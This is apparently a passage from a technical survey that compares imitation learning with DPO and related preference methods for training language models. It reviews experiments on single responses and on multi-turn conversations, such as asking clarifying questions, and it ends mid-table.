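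Giving a model its history can have the same effect. In a driving study by Wang and colleagues that de Haan and colleagues cite, a model that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't. When it drove, it covered about half the distance the other model did and had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, although the number of collisions varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the tendency to repeat the previous action the copycat problem. The problem persists in current robotics. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known case has needed its own remedy or expensive queries to an expert, and some researchers attribute the problem to covariate shift rather than to the model mistaking what causes the expert's actions. None of this evidence comes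 from dialogue, but a chatbot's history always includes its previous actions.

In conversation, a model can treat its own earlier statements as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, open with an imagined fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that it's tacos, and later returns to cheeseburgers. They explain the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. The records don't show what the expert knew, so the model opens each box half the time. But in every record, the chosen box contained the prize. Having opened box 1, the model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half:

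$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid \text{open 1})=1,\qquad P(\text{prize in 1}\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{open 1}))=\tfrac12$$

In the first expression, opening the box is evidence of what the opener knew. In the second, $\mathrm{do}$ marks an action that the model chose without that knowledge, so the action is not evidence of where the prize is.

The margin example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the demonstrations come from an analyst who knew from a meeting that the client meant operating margin and so answered 12% without asking. A model that imitates these transcripts may answer 12% by chance. Two turns later, the 12% in the history looks like evidence that the client means operating margin, because in the transcripts the analyst gave that answer only when the client did. The model then builds a forecast on it. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the model can see everything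 the expert acted on. They also propose training on counterfactual errors, which compare the model's own action with what the expert would have done in its place.

### Whose history the pairs continue

A preference pair could directly teach a model to check an earlier guess before relying on it. The pair's history would contain an unconfirmed guess, the chosen response would check it, and the rejected response would build on it. Conversations logged from careful demonstrators rarely contain such guesses. DPO on logged pairs therefore has the same gap as imitation, because both responses in each pair follow a history that the model did not write.

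Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, separate two questions that can be confused when discussing this gap: which situations a model reaches, and how likely it is to act well in them. Preference pairs on logged histories address the second question only for the situations in the log. Generating fresh responses to a logged history makes only the last turn on-policy.

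*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) tested these combinations with Llama 3 8B Instruct. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the user in conversations of up to five turns, and the same reward model labelled all the pairs. The table covers three DPO runs that compared only last turns. Each percentage is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's conversation to the starting model's.

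| Author of the history | Author of the two responses | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Dataset | 51.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| Dataset | Model in training | 56.2 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| Model in training | Model in training | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |

DPO on entirely logged pairs made the model worse. On-policy responses added six points to the average, and on-policy histories added two more. With 500 test conversations, each turn's figure has a standard error of about two points, so that two-point gain could be chance. The on-policy histories also contained questions from the same simulated user as the test, which may have raised the score.

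A second experiment removed that difference by taking the user's questions from the dataset in every run. It used REBEL, a related preference method that fits the size of the difference between two rewards. On-policy histories raised the win rate from 70.4% to 73.4% on one dataset and from 79.6% to 80.2% on another. These gains agree with the theory but are small in conversations this short. Gao and colleagues included no imitation run, so their results help show how to build preference data but can't show whether preference-based training beats imitation.

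### Where the preference attaches

A preference can apply to the last turn, to a segment of several turns, or to a whole conversation. Last-turn comparisons are the cheapest to collect, because a rater reads one history and compares two possible replies. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) points out that this is a poor way to judge a clarifying question. A direct answer usually looks better, and the benefit of the question appears only after the user replies and the assistant uses the reply.

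Raters can see some of a response's later consequences when they compare segments, which are continuations of the same history that run for several turns. Segment-level DPO works this way, and Chen and colleagues' extension of DPO similarly simulates later turns before evaluating a response. The segment has to be long enough to include the later benefit. A question in the second turn that prevents an error in the eighth gets no credit in a three-turn segment.

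Comparing whole conversations captures every consequence of a turn, but one label covers many turns and does not show which one mattered. Lang and colleagues address this in their method, MTPO, with a second network that predicts, from any point in a conversation, how the finished conversation will compare with others. During training, the model generates two full conversations from the same opening, and a preference model estimates which is better. Training makes a turn more likely if it improves the predicted result. They proved that, in an idealised setting, MTPO converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the comparison includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

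The experiments tested the method on lessons in which a teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student. RLHF on whole lessons beat RLHF on single replies in 82% of comparisons with a 3-billion-parameter model, but in only 55% with a 770-million-parameter model. The best version of MTPO beat imitation 96% of the time at the larger size, but this is weak evidence against imitation. The prompt for generating the demonstrations gave the teacher only "a small chance" of succeeding, so the imitation model learned from many poor lessons.

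REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, scores whole conversations but gives the credit to one turn. The current model talks to the simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn and writes two different responses there, $y$ and $y'$. It then continues both conversations to the end, and a reward model gives them scores $r$ and $r'$. Training minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[h_\theta(y)-h_\theta(y')\right]-\left[r-r'\right]\right)^2$$

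where $h_\theta$ measures the change in log-probability from the model that generated the conversations, and $\eta$ controls how far each round of training moves it. If a conversation that begins with a question ends with a score of 0.8 and one that begins with a guess ends with 0.5, the question receives a credit of 0.3, however it looked at the time. A single difference is noisy because the later turns vary, but the average over many is correct. Unlike DPO, this loss also has a target, so it stops widening the margin once the two bracketed terms match.

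The closest comparison for REFUEL is a version of REBEL that also continues both conversations to the end but starts from logged histories. At the fifth turn, REFUEL after one round of training won 59.4% of comparisons with the starting model, against 54.6% for REBEL. At the first turn REFUEL was behind, at 54.6% against 58.3%. When the questions came from the dataset, Gao and colleagues found that REFUEL had a much larger lead on one collection, 79.6% against 34.4%, and a small one on the other, 82.8% against 78.6%. Logged histories can therefore greatly reduce performance in some settings, though the size of the effect is hard to predict.

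Methods that score whole conversations also need a reward model that can judge them. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that the multi-turn pairs in common preference datasets often differ only in the final turn. They generated 31,000 extra pairs of conversations in which the worse assistant received a subtly altered instruction in every simulated turn. A reward model trained with these pairs was better at choosing replies over three turns than one trained without them. Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote the extra pairs and judged the result, so the reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences.

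### Why on-policy training gets more from the same comparisons

The extra benefit of on-policy responses over imitation has to come from judging them against each other. Suppose instead that every pair sets a demonstration against a random response from the model itself. In the log-linear model, the features of the rejected responses then average out to $\bar f(x)$, so the first DPO step is on average proportional to the imitation step. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a linear version of the DPO loss, the two steps remain equal on average throughout training, in any model.

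In RLHF, a reward model scores the responses. It learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses directly, so it cannot add information about people's preferences beyond what the comparisons contain. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO end with the same policy if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that DPO worked better on on-policy pairs, which are made from the model's own summaries, than on the original human comparisons of Reddit summaries. All the DPO runs used the same human comparisons, imitation-trained starting point and loss. For the on-policy pairs, a reward model trained on the human comparisons scored 25 summaries that the language model wrote for each post, and the highest-scoring summary was paired with the lowest. GPT-4o preferred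 a 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 26.2% of the time after imitation, 49.7% after DPO on the original pairs and 56.1% after DPO on the on-policy pairs. A second pass over the original pairs brought ordinary DPO only to 52.2%, so extra training does not explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for on-policy pairs added almost nothing, so the fresh samples are unlikely to help simply because there are more of them.

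Swamy and colleagues argue that judging an output is easier to learn than producing one. A model can judge a path through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a path it must know the right direction at every junction. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to learn a simple reward model but not enough to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning searches only among policies that do well under that simple reward, a much smaller set than DPO searches. With unlimited comparisons, reinforcement learning should lose this advantage over DPO.

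If this is right, on-policy training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as producing, and Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways. For two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, on-policy training added about one percentage point. It added nothing when the score was word overlap with a particular human summary. To judge well by that score, a reward model would need enough information to reproduce the human summary, so judging is as hard as writing it. As the theory predicts, for full-length summaries, reward models much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones did.

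Swamy and colleagues' theory predicts that preference-based training has a larger advantage over imitation in multi-turn tasks, where producing a good conversation takes more planning than recognising one. They did not test this. A larger gap would not by itself confirm their theory, because on-policy conversations also let a model practise recovering from its own mistakes. They argue that this benefit doesn't obviously apply within a single response, since a language model cannot delete tokens it has already written. In a conversation, however, it can correct itself in the next turn.

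## Experiments on single responses with matched data

To test whether the theoretical advantages of preference pairs appear in practice, experiments need to compare preference-based training with imitation on matched data. Most of these experiments use single-response tasks, so the two methods can't lead the model into different conversations. Across them, DPO has beaten imitation, tied with it, and left a model much worse than it was before training.

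### A new format and new tasks

Before training a model with reinforcement learning, developers often give it a short "cold start", usually by imitation, so that it already answers in the required format. In *Metis-SPECS*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether DPO would work better than imitation for this step, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images. The training prompt told the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its final answer in another. Both responses in each pair gave the correct answer, but the chosen one followed the format and the rejected one broke it, for example by leaving out the tags. For imitation, they used the same number of examples but only the chosen responses.

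The researchers then tested the models with the training prompt and with one that asked for differently named tags. Imitation learned the training format fastest but did poorly with the new tags. DPO improved more slowly at first but did better with the new tags. DPO with an added imitation term on the chosen response did best overall.

To put both tests into one number, Chen, Shi and colleagues define a Generalization Factor. $G_{\text{ID}}$ is the gain over the starting model on tasks with the training format, and $G_{\text{OOD}}$ is the gain on tasks with a different format, both after training on $n$ examples:

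$$\Gamma(n)=\frac{(1+b^2)\,G_{\text{ID}}\,G_{\text{OOD}}}{b^2\,G_{\text{ID}}+G_{\text{OOD}}}$$

They set $b$ to 2, which gives more weight to the new format. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that imitation gains 0.40 on the training format and 0.10 on the new one, while DPO gains 0.30 and 0.25. The plain averages are close, at 0.25 for imitation and 0.275 for DPO. The factor is 0.12 for imitation and 0.26 for DPO, because a small gain on either format lowers it.

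The formula comes from the F-score, which combines quantities between 0 and 1, so it can give misleading values when training makes a model worse. For example, a gain of 0.05 on the training format and a loss of 0.25 on the new format give a factor of 1.25, although a model that improved on both formats could not get a factor above 1.

In this experiment, preference training taught surface form, as the researchers intended. Both responses in each pair were correct, so the contrast did not favour better reasoning, which the researchers left to the later reinforcement learning. The result is evidence that a format learned through DPO carries over better to new tags, but not that DPO teaches a model how to solve problems.

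Even the result on format has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to use whatever tags the prompt asks for. But the starting model already used the correct format in 42% of its responses to the training questions, so DPO may instead have done less damage to an existing ability. The training pairs can't separate these explanations, because every prompt asked for the same tags.

The difference persisted after both models received the same reinforcement learning. The model with the preference-based cold start averaged 50.0 on five benchmarks, against 47.7 for the model with the imitation cold start. The preference-based cold start included the imitation term. Without it, the chosen responses lost probability along with the rejected ones, another case of likelihood displacement. Compared with pairs that differed only in format, pairs that also differed in correctness gave a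 slightly higher average before reinforcement learning (47.7 against 47.3) but a lower one afterwards (48.7 against 50.0).

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, also trained models that answer questions about images, but tested them on a wide range of other tasks. Their models had already imitated about 3.2 million examples. They then trained each model on 20,000 further questions, either by imitating the chosen answers or by running DPO on the pairs. On 16 benchmarks, DPO's lead was larger on tasks that relied more on the image. With one image encoder (the part of the model that turns a picture into vectors), DPO led by 4.2 points on reading text and charts and by 2.4 points on tests of visual detail. On questions that depend mainly on scientific or mathematical knowledge, the difference was about 0.3 points. A smaller model averaged 60.4 after DPO on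 3,000 pairs and 59.5 after imitating 40,000 chosen answers.

We would expect this pattern if shared content cancels within a pair. In one of their examples, both answers say that a window has curtains, but one describes a floral pattern and the other describes white fabric. Much of the training signal should then concern the detail that the model has to find in the picture. The gain also went beyond how the model phrased its answers. When Song and colleagues froze their largest encoders and connected them to a new language model, it averaged 56.7 with the DPO-trained encoder and 55.4 with the imitation-trained one.

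The paper acknowledges that DPO had more supervision, because it saw two answers to each question. The models had also already imitated so many examples that 20,000 more may have added little. In a separate test on a 3-billion-parameter model, a reinforcement learning method that scores the model's own answers beat imitation by 3.1 points over the same number of training steps. Learning from comparisons may therefore not be the only way to get these gains.

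### When the good responses are poor examples

Geng and colleagues tested what a model can learn from preference pairs when even the better response is weak. They took an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been trained by imitation and ran DPO on pairs of responses from smaller models. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses, the trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 DPO model, which learned from chosen responses written by much stronger models. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote them, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 5.5 points, even though the Llama model is worse at those problems than the model being trained.

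The comparison with the official model compares two sets of preference data, so it doesn't show what imitation would have done. In the matched comparisons on bold headings and Olmo 3, imitating the chosen responses and running DPO on the pairs moved the model in opposite directions. Imitation moves a model towards its teacher, so a weak teacher can hold it back, while DPO moves the model along the difference between two teachers, which can take it past both.

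Correct responses can also be poor examples. A mathematics solution can reach the right answer despite an irrelevant or mistaken step, and imitation makes that step more likely too. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), which used solutions written by capable models, found that training only on correct solutions could strengthen such spurious patterns, so that more data brought no improvement or even made the model worse.

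Adding incorrect solutions, with a training signal for each step, helped the model unlearn these patterns. The gain was similar to that from eight times as much synthetic data. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the incorrect solutions, because the step-by-step signal also identifies where a solution went wrong, which an ordinary preference pair doesn't do. Better demonstrations also helped, as imitating correct solutions written by the trained model itself doubled the benefit from the same set of problems.

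### When the demonstrations are good

Autocomplete in a code editor fills the gap between the text before and after the cursor. Small models often fill it with invented code, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. To correct this, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues built 100,000 pairs of responses in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026). The chosen response was the developer's real code, and the rejected one was a plausible invention by a much stronger model, such as the same line with a made-up method name. These pairs come close to the theoretical ideal because the two responses often differ only in the mistake.

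The researchers trained two sizes of a Qwen coding model with three methods. Imitation used only the developers' code, while DPO and ORPO used the full pairs. ORPO adds a term to the imitation loss that contrasts the two responses, and it needs no reference model. The table gives the percentage of 1,950 test gaps that each model filled exactly as the developer had.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
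|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 42.9 |
| Imitation | 58.7 | 61.7 |
| ORPO | 59.7 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 24.2 |

The inventions added at most one point to the model's gain from the developers' code, and DPO left both models far worse than before training. The gains from imitation also transferred to programming languages that were not in the training data. On C++, for example, the larger model's score rose from 27.2% to 67.2% after imitation.

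Erfanian and colleagues blame DPO's collapse on completions that run past the end of the gap. But when they cut every completion to the correct number of lines, the larger DPO model's score rose only from 24.2% to 25.8%, which suggests that overlong completions are only a small part of the problem. Likelihood displacement is another plausible cause, since lowering the probability of an invented line can also lower that of a nearly identical correct one. Confirming this would require tracking the probability of the developers' code during training.

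Poor settings may also have contributed. The project's records list 31 completed imitation runs but only four preference runs, one each for DPO and ORPO at each of the two model sizes, and the paper gives no settings specific to DPO. Imitation results also depended heavily on the amount of data: the larger model scored 26.9% with 20,000 examples, well below its score before training, and 61.7% with 50,000. A single DPO run at each size is therefore weak evidence about what DPO could do on these pairs.

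The smaller DPO model still matched or beat the imitation-trained one on three sets of Python gaps. The largest difference was on gaps of several lines, where the starting model scored 27.1%, the DPO model 19.5% and the imitation-trained model 11.0%. The researchers think the smaller model learned to write short completions everywhere because almost all the training examples were short. This is a clear case of imitation teaching surface form. But ORPO, which adds the bad responses to the imitation loss, scored even lower, at 9.3%, so adding them did not stop the model from picking up the length of the good ones.

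Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, tested whether training on preference pairs adds anything once a model has learned to imitate expert answers. Seven scholars prepared about 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 preference pairs that apply a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law. The researchers trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model: one with neither set, one with the demonstrations and one with both. Three senior scholars then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model wrote each answer.

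The demonstrations had a large effect, though they made up only about 0.1% of the imitation data. The scholars favoured the model trained on them in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%, and the rest were ties or joint failures. Length may explain some of this gap, because imitation raised the average answer from 152 to 340 words and longer answers tended to win. Adding the preference pairs hardly changed the length. When the two trained models were compared directly, the scholars favoured the one trained on both the demonstrations and the preference pairs in 28.0% of judgments and the one trained without the pairs in 20.9%. This difference was not statistically significant when judged by the majority verdict on each question ($p=0.166$).

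The test could easily have missed a modest effect. The scholars' agreement in this comparison was only 0.036, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and a quarter of the questions had no majority verdict. The model that received only demonstrations from the new data had also gone through DPO, on about 190,000 general pairs. The experiment therefore measured the effect of making the preference data slightly larger and more relevant, not the effect of DPO itself. Experts had written the chosen response in 91% of the new pairs, and the model had probably already imitated most of those responses.

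The third result in favour of imitation comes from a task where the two losses barely differ. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. DPO used the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. Accuracy was 89.9% after imitation, 89.5% after DPO and 90.1% after both in sequence. Each figure comes from a single run.

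With only two possible answers, naming the wrong one adds no information. If $z$ is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, the probability of the correct label is $\sigma(z)$. The loss that Feng and Yang give for DPO leaves out the reference model, so the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

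Both fall only when $z$ rises, and they would be identical at $\beta=1$. We can infer little about conversation from the near tie, because a conversational response can be wrong in many ways.

They also had GPT-2 continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. DPO raised a 100-point measure of overlap with the original by at most 0.28 points, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. This fits the theory, which predicts little extra benefit from pairing demonstrations with random samples from the model. But that run used fewer than 100 pairs, so it could hardly have detected a difference.

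### More reliable answers and more training

A comparison with matched data can still give one method more training. In the experiments by Chen, Shi and colleagues, a cold start with preference pairs took 2.2 times as much computation as imitation on the same prompts, although it ran for only 6% longer. DPO also usually follows imitation, so the model gets an extra stage of training. More imitation training might have improved the model too.

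Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) included that control in *Sequent-Prover*, on a multi-turn task. Their models translate a problem into a logic program and run it through Z3, which checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The models then read the result, revise the program if necessary and give an answer. The researchers collected trajectories from a teacher model and trained student models to imitate the ones that reached the right answer with a sound logic program. They then used DPO to train the students to prefer these trajectories to ones that had failed, or that had reached the right answer with weak support from the solver.

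DPO barely changed which problems the models could solve. Each model made four attempts at 7,254 problems. At 4 billion parameters, the imitation-trained model and the DPO model both solved the same 7,213 at least once. Only the DPO model solved another 25, and only the imitation-trained model solved another 8. However, DPO raised the share of problems solved on all four attempts from 89.2% to 91.7% at this size, and from 97.1% to 98.6% at 27 billion parameters. The smaller DPO model also needed fewer calls to the solver on average, 2.5 against 2.8.

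Ganguly and colleagues trained a version of the smaller model with further imitation instead of DPO, using the same amount of computation. Across five hard benchmarks, the further imitation improved reliability as much as DPO did.

| Training | Correct on an average attempt | Solved at least once in four | Solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| More imitation | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
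| Imitation, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |

The extra training could explain the whole gain in problems solved on all four attempts. DPO did slightly better than further imitation on the other two measures, and it did not reduce the number of problems solved at least once, as further imitation did. The differences are small, but they suggest that more imitation made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve while reducing the range of problems it could solve at all.

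### A style that the model almost never uses

Preference training can also reduce its loss without producing the intended behaviour. In one informal experiment, a researcher ran DPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using answers in pirate speech as the chosen responses and ordinary answers as the rejected ones. The trained model mostly kept speaking normally. Of the changes the researcher tried, lowering $\beta$ worked best. The model then spoke like a pirate some of the time, but its answers were damaged, even on prompts like those used in training.

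A second researcher saw the same failure, then added a sentence to every training and test prompt telling the model to play a fictional character. With this sentence, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model spoke like a pirate in about 60% of its answers to new prompts. The model was also much larger, which may explain part of the improvement. Measuring DPO's own contribution would also require knowing how often the model spoke like a pirate with that sentence before training.

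The second researcher proposed two conditions for DPO to produce a behaviour. First, the model must represent the difference between the paired responses in terms of that behaviour, in this case as pirate speech versus ordinary speech rather than, say, one writer versus another. Second, the behaviour must be close enough to what the model already does that widening the margin on the training pairs also brings it out on new prompts.

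Under the DPO loss, a preferred answer that starts out very unlikely can remain so after training. Suppose a pirate answer begins with a log-probability of −200 and the ordinary answer with −50, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Once training has shifted the margin by 50 in the pirate answer's favour, the loss is $-\log\sigma(5)$, or about 0.007, and little training signal remains. But the pirate answer is still behind by 100 in log-probability, so the model will practically never give it. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the loss at the same point is 0.47, so training continues to shift the margin. This fits the researcher's experience that a lower $\beta$ helped. The imitation loss on the pirate answer, by contrast, stays high until that answer becomes likely.

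The answer format in *Metis-SPECS* was much easier to bring out because the starting model already used it 42% of the time. A model that almost never asks clarifying questions would be closer to the pirate case, and would probably need demonstrations of asking before it could learn from preference pairs when to ask.

### How far each test went

The tests differ in what they held equal and how far they departed from the training data. Most measured the trained behaviour on new material. Only the test with renamed tags required the model to do something different from what its training examples showed.

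| Study | What was matched | Shift tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Shi and colleagues | Prompts, chosen responses and number of examples | Tags with new names | DPO better on the new tags, imitation faster on the old ones, DPO with an imitation term best overall |
| Song and colleagues | Starting model, questions and chosen answers | Other tasks with images | DPO ahead, mainly where visual detail matters |
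| Geng and colleagues | Starting model, with different preference data | General benchmarks | Pairs from weak models as good as data from strong ones |
| *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* | Type of task, with a step-by-step signal added | Mathematics only | Bad solutions worth about eight times the data |
| Erfanian and colleagues | Starting model and chosen code | Unseen code, including new languages | Imitation level with ORPO, DPO far worse |
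| Sencar and colleagues | Starting model, demonstrations and general preference data | New questions on similar topics | No significant gain from the added pairs |
| Feng and Yang | Starting model and labelled examples | New examples of the same task | All methods within 0.6 points |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Amount of training computation | Five hard benchmarks | More imitation as reliable as DPO |
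| Informal pirate test | No imitation run | New prompts | Mostly ordinary speech until the prompt asked for a fictional character |

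## Experiments on multi-turn conversations

In a multi-turn conversation, a model can mishandle its own earlier turn or ignore the answer to a question it asked. Neither failure can occur in a single response, so experiments on dialogue are the most direct evidence on whether preference-based training teaches procedures that imitation doesn't. But few of these experiments use the same good responses for both methods, and even fewer test a model on a different kind of conversation from the ones it trained on.

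### The same request, alone and in conversation

In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) compared how well a model answers the same request on its own and at the end of a conversation. They took requests from AlpacaEval, a standard single-turn test, and placed each one after up to seven earlier user turns on the same topic. In one example, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport, then tells the model to describe a championship's winning play as a commentator would. The model answers the last request twice, once with the earlier turns and once without, and GPT-4.1 picks the better answer. The self-comparison score is the percentage of cases in which GPT-4.1 prefers the answer given with the earlier turns, so 50% means that those turns make no difference. GPT-5 Chat, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 40.2%, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B scored 53.2%.

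They then tried to raise the score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, starting from the checkpoint at the end of its imitation stage. To build training conversations, they took requests from real users, had GPT-4.1 write paraphrases or related questions, and put these before the original request. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B wrote the responses for imitation and the chosen responses for DPO. Much weaker models wrote the rejected responses, as in delta learning. The table also gives the win rate against GPT-4's single-turn answers and scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and MMLU, a test of knowledge.

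| Training | Self-comparison | Against GPT-4 | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30.1 | 10.0 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Imitation, 10,000 conversations | 42.9 | 24.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| DPO, single-turn pairs only | 35.0 | 37.4 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO, 10,000 conversations added | 41.2 | 39.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO, 20,000 conversations added | 44.2 | 43.4 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

DPO raised the self-comparison score by almost five points before any training on the new conversations. Training on 10,000 of them brought the score to 41.2, slightly below imitation's 42.9. The highest score, 44.2, came from twice as many conversations, including some in which a model also played the user. Since each figure comes from a single run, I would treat the two methods as equal on this measure. DPO's answers were much better in absolute terms, but most of that lead came from the earlier training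 on single-turn pairs.

DPO also preserved the model's other skills, while imitation lowered its scores on both IFEval and MMLU by about five points. Graf and colleagues suggest that imitation depends more than DPO does on how good the copied responses are. The difference could also come from how they mixed the data. They continued imitation training on the new conversations, but for DPO they added the conversations to Olmo 3's full set of preference pairs, of which 10,000 conversations made up less than 5%. A fairer test would mix the new conversations into the original imitation data as well.

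In another experiment, Graf and colleagues cut every added conversation to a single turn, and much of the gain remained. Imitation raised the self-comparison score to 40.2, compared with 41.9 for the full conversations from the same set. DPO reached 38.9 with single turns and 40.9 with full conversations.

The test also requires little skill at handling a conversation. Every request makes sense without the earlier turns, so the model never has to remember what the user said. GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them instead, the models trained on conversations lost at most 1.5 points. The simulated users also never object to an answer, so the test could not detect the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found after DPO on one of the two pairings used here, Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B. The improvement therefore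 shows that the models score better on conversations built much like their training data, but it is little evidence that they learned a procedure.

### When to ask a clarifying question

Chen and colleagues designed Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), their extension of DPO, to teach a model when to ask and when to answer from a small number of conversations. It works as follows:

1. The response in the dataset starts as the chosen one. If it asks a question, Gemini Ultra writes an answer as the rejected response; if it answers, Gemini writes a question.
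2. During training, the model writes its own response to the same history, and a second model classifies it as asking or answering.
3. If the model took the wrong action, its response replaces the rejected one.
4. If it took the right action, a simulated user replies to any clarifying question, and the exchange continues until the model gives an answer.
5. If that answer is close enough to the correct one, the model's exchange replaces the chosen response. Otherwise it replaces the rejected one.
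6. The model then takes a DPO step on the updated pair.

Suppose the dataset's assistant asks which margin the user means. If the model guesses 12% instead, that guess becomes the rejected response. If the model asks, is told that the user wants the gross margin and still answers 12%, the whole exchange becomes the rejected response. One side of the pair therefore always comes from the model's own behaviour, but the earlier conversation still comes from the dataset.

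The table compares ACT with imitation and with the ordinary DPO baseline trained on pairs from two Gemini models. PACIFIC is the set of conversations about financial tables. AmbigSQL contains requests for database queries, half of them made ambiguous by removing a detail such as which columns the user wants.

| Test | Training conversations | Imitation | Ordinary DPO | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
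| PACIFIC, choice of action (macro F1) | 50 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 82.2 |
| | 100 | 82.3 | 61.3 | 86.0 |
| | 250 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| AmbigSQL, choice of action (% correct) | 50 | 77.4 | 72.1 | 80.8 |
| | 100 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 99.2 |
| | 250 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| AmbigSQL, query after clarification (% correct) | 50 | 13.9 | 31.3 | 38.1 |
| | 100 | 34.3 | 37.7 | 49.6 |
| | 250 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 53.0 |

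On both tasks, imitation learned when to ask almost as well as ACT once it had 250 conversations. On AmbigSQL with 100 conversations, ACT's main advantage was in using the user's reply. Imitation chose the right action 97.2% of the time, but after a clarifying question it wrote the correct query only 34.3% of the time, compared with 49.6% for ACT. Imitating all 14,000 available conversations raised imitation's score on these queries to 60.4%, above anything ACT reached with 250.

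On-policy responses contributed most to ACT's lead with 50 PACIFIC conversations, but the contrast between actions was also necessary. When Chen and colleagues picked both actions in each pair at random, macro F1 fell to 63.2, lower than with imitation.

The gain also varied with the starting model. On the same 50 conversations, ACT beat imitation by 18 points starting from Mistral 7B, but by 5 starting from the smaller Gemma 2B. On Abg-CoQA, a set of reading-comprehension conversations, the scores for choice of action were too noisy to rank the methods. Imitation's macro F1 rose from 44.6 to 52.6 as the data doubled, then fell to 45.1 with 250 conversations. ACT's final answers were still the closest to the correct ones at every data size.

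A model that always asks gets a low macro F1 score, so the PACIFIC result is better evidence that the model learned when to ask than a rise in the number of questions would be. But each model was trained and tested on the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that learned to ask about financial tables would also ask about a database.

### Imitation with weights

ACT uses failed conversations as rejected examples, but imitation can also take account of how well a conversation went. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, train a model to maximise

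$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x,\tau_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $\tau$ is a logged conversation, $a_t$ is the assistant's response in turn $t$, and $\tau_{<t}$ is the conversation before that turn. The reward $r$ is a score for the whole conversation, scaled between 0 and 1. If every conversation had a reward of 1, this would be ordinary imitation.

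They call this method Refit. A second version, Swift, standardises the rewards within each task by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose three attempts at a task earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Refit uses these rewards as weights, so it makes even the worst attempt more likely. Swift turns them into 1, 0 and −1, which makes the worst attempt less likely. With only two attempts, Swift would always give them equal and opposite weights, and its update would point in the same direction as the first DPO step on that pair. Swift therefore compares attempts, so only Refit tests whether weighted imitation is enough.

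The training log contains three attempts by Llama 3.1 8B at each task, each a three-turn conversation scored by GPT-4o. All the methods learned from this log. One baseline imitated the highest-scoring conversations, and in the experiments on clarifying questions it also had a distillation step. Another, modelled on ACT, ran DPO on better and worse responses at each step. The table shows how often each model reached the correct answer when the prompt encouraged it to ask questions first.

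| Training | OpenBookQA | SciQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% |
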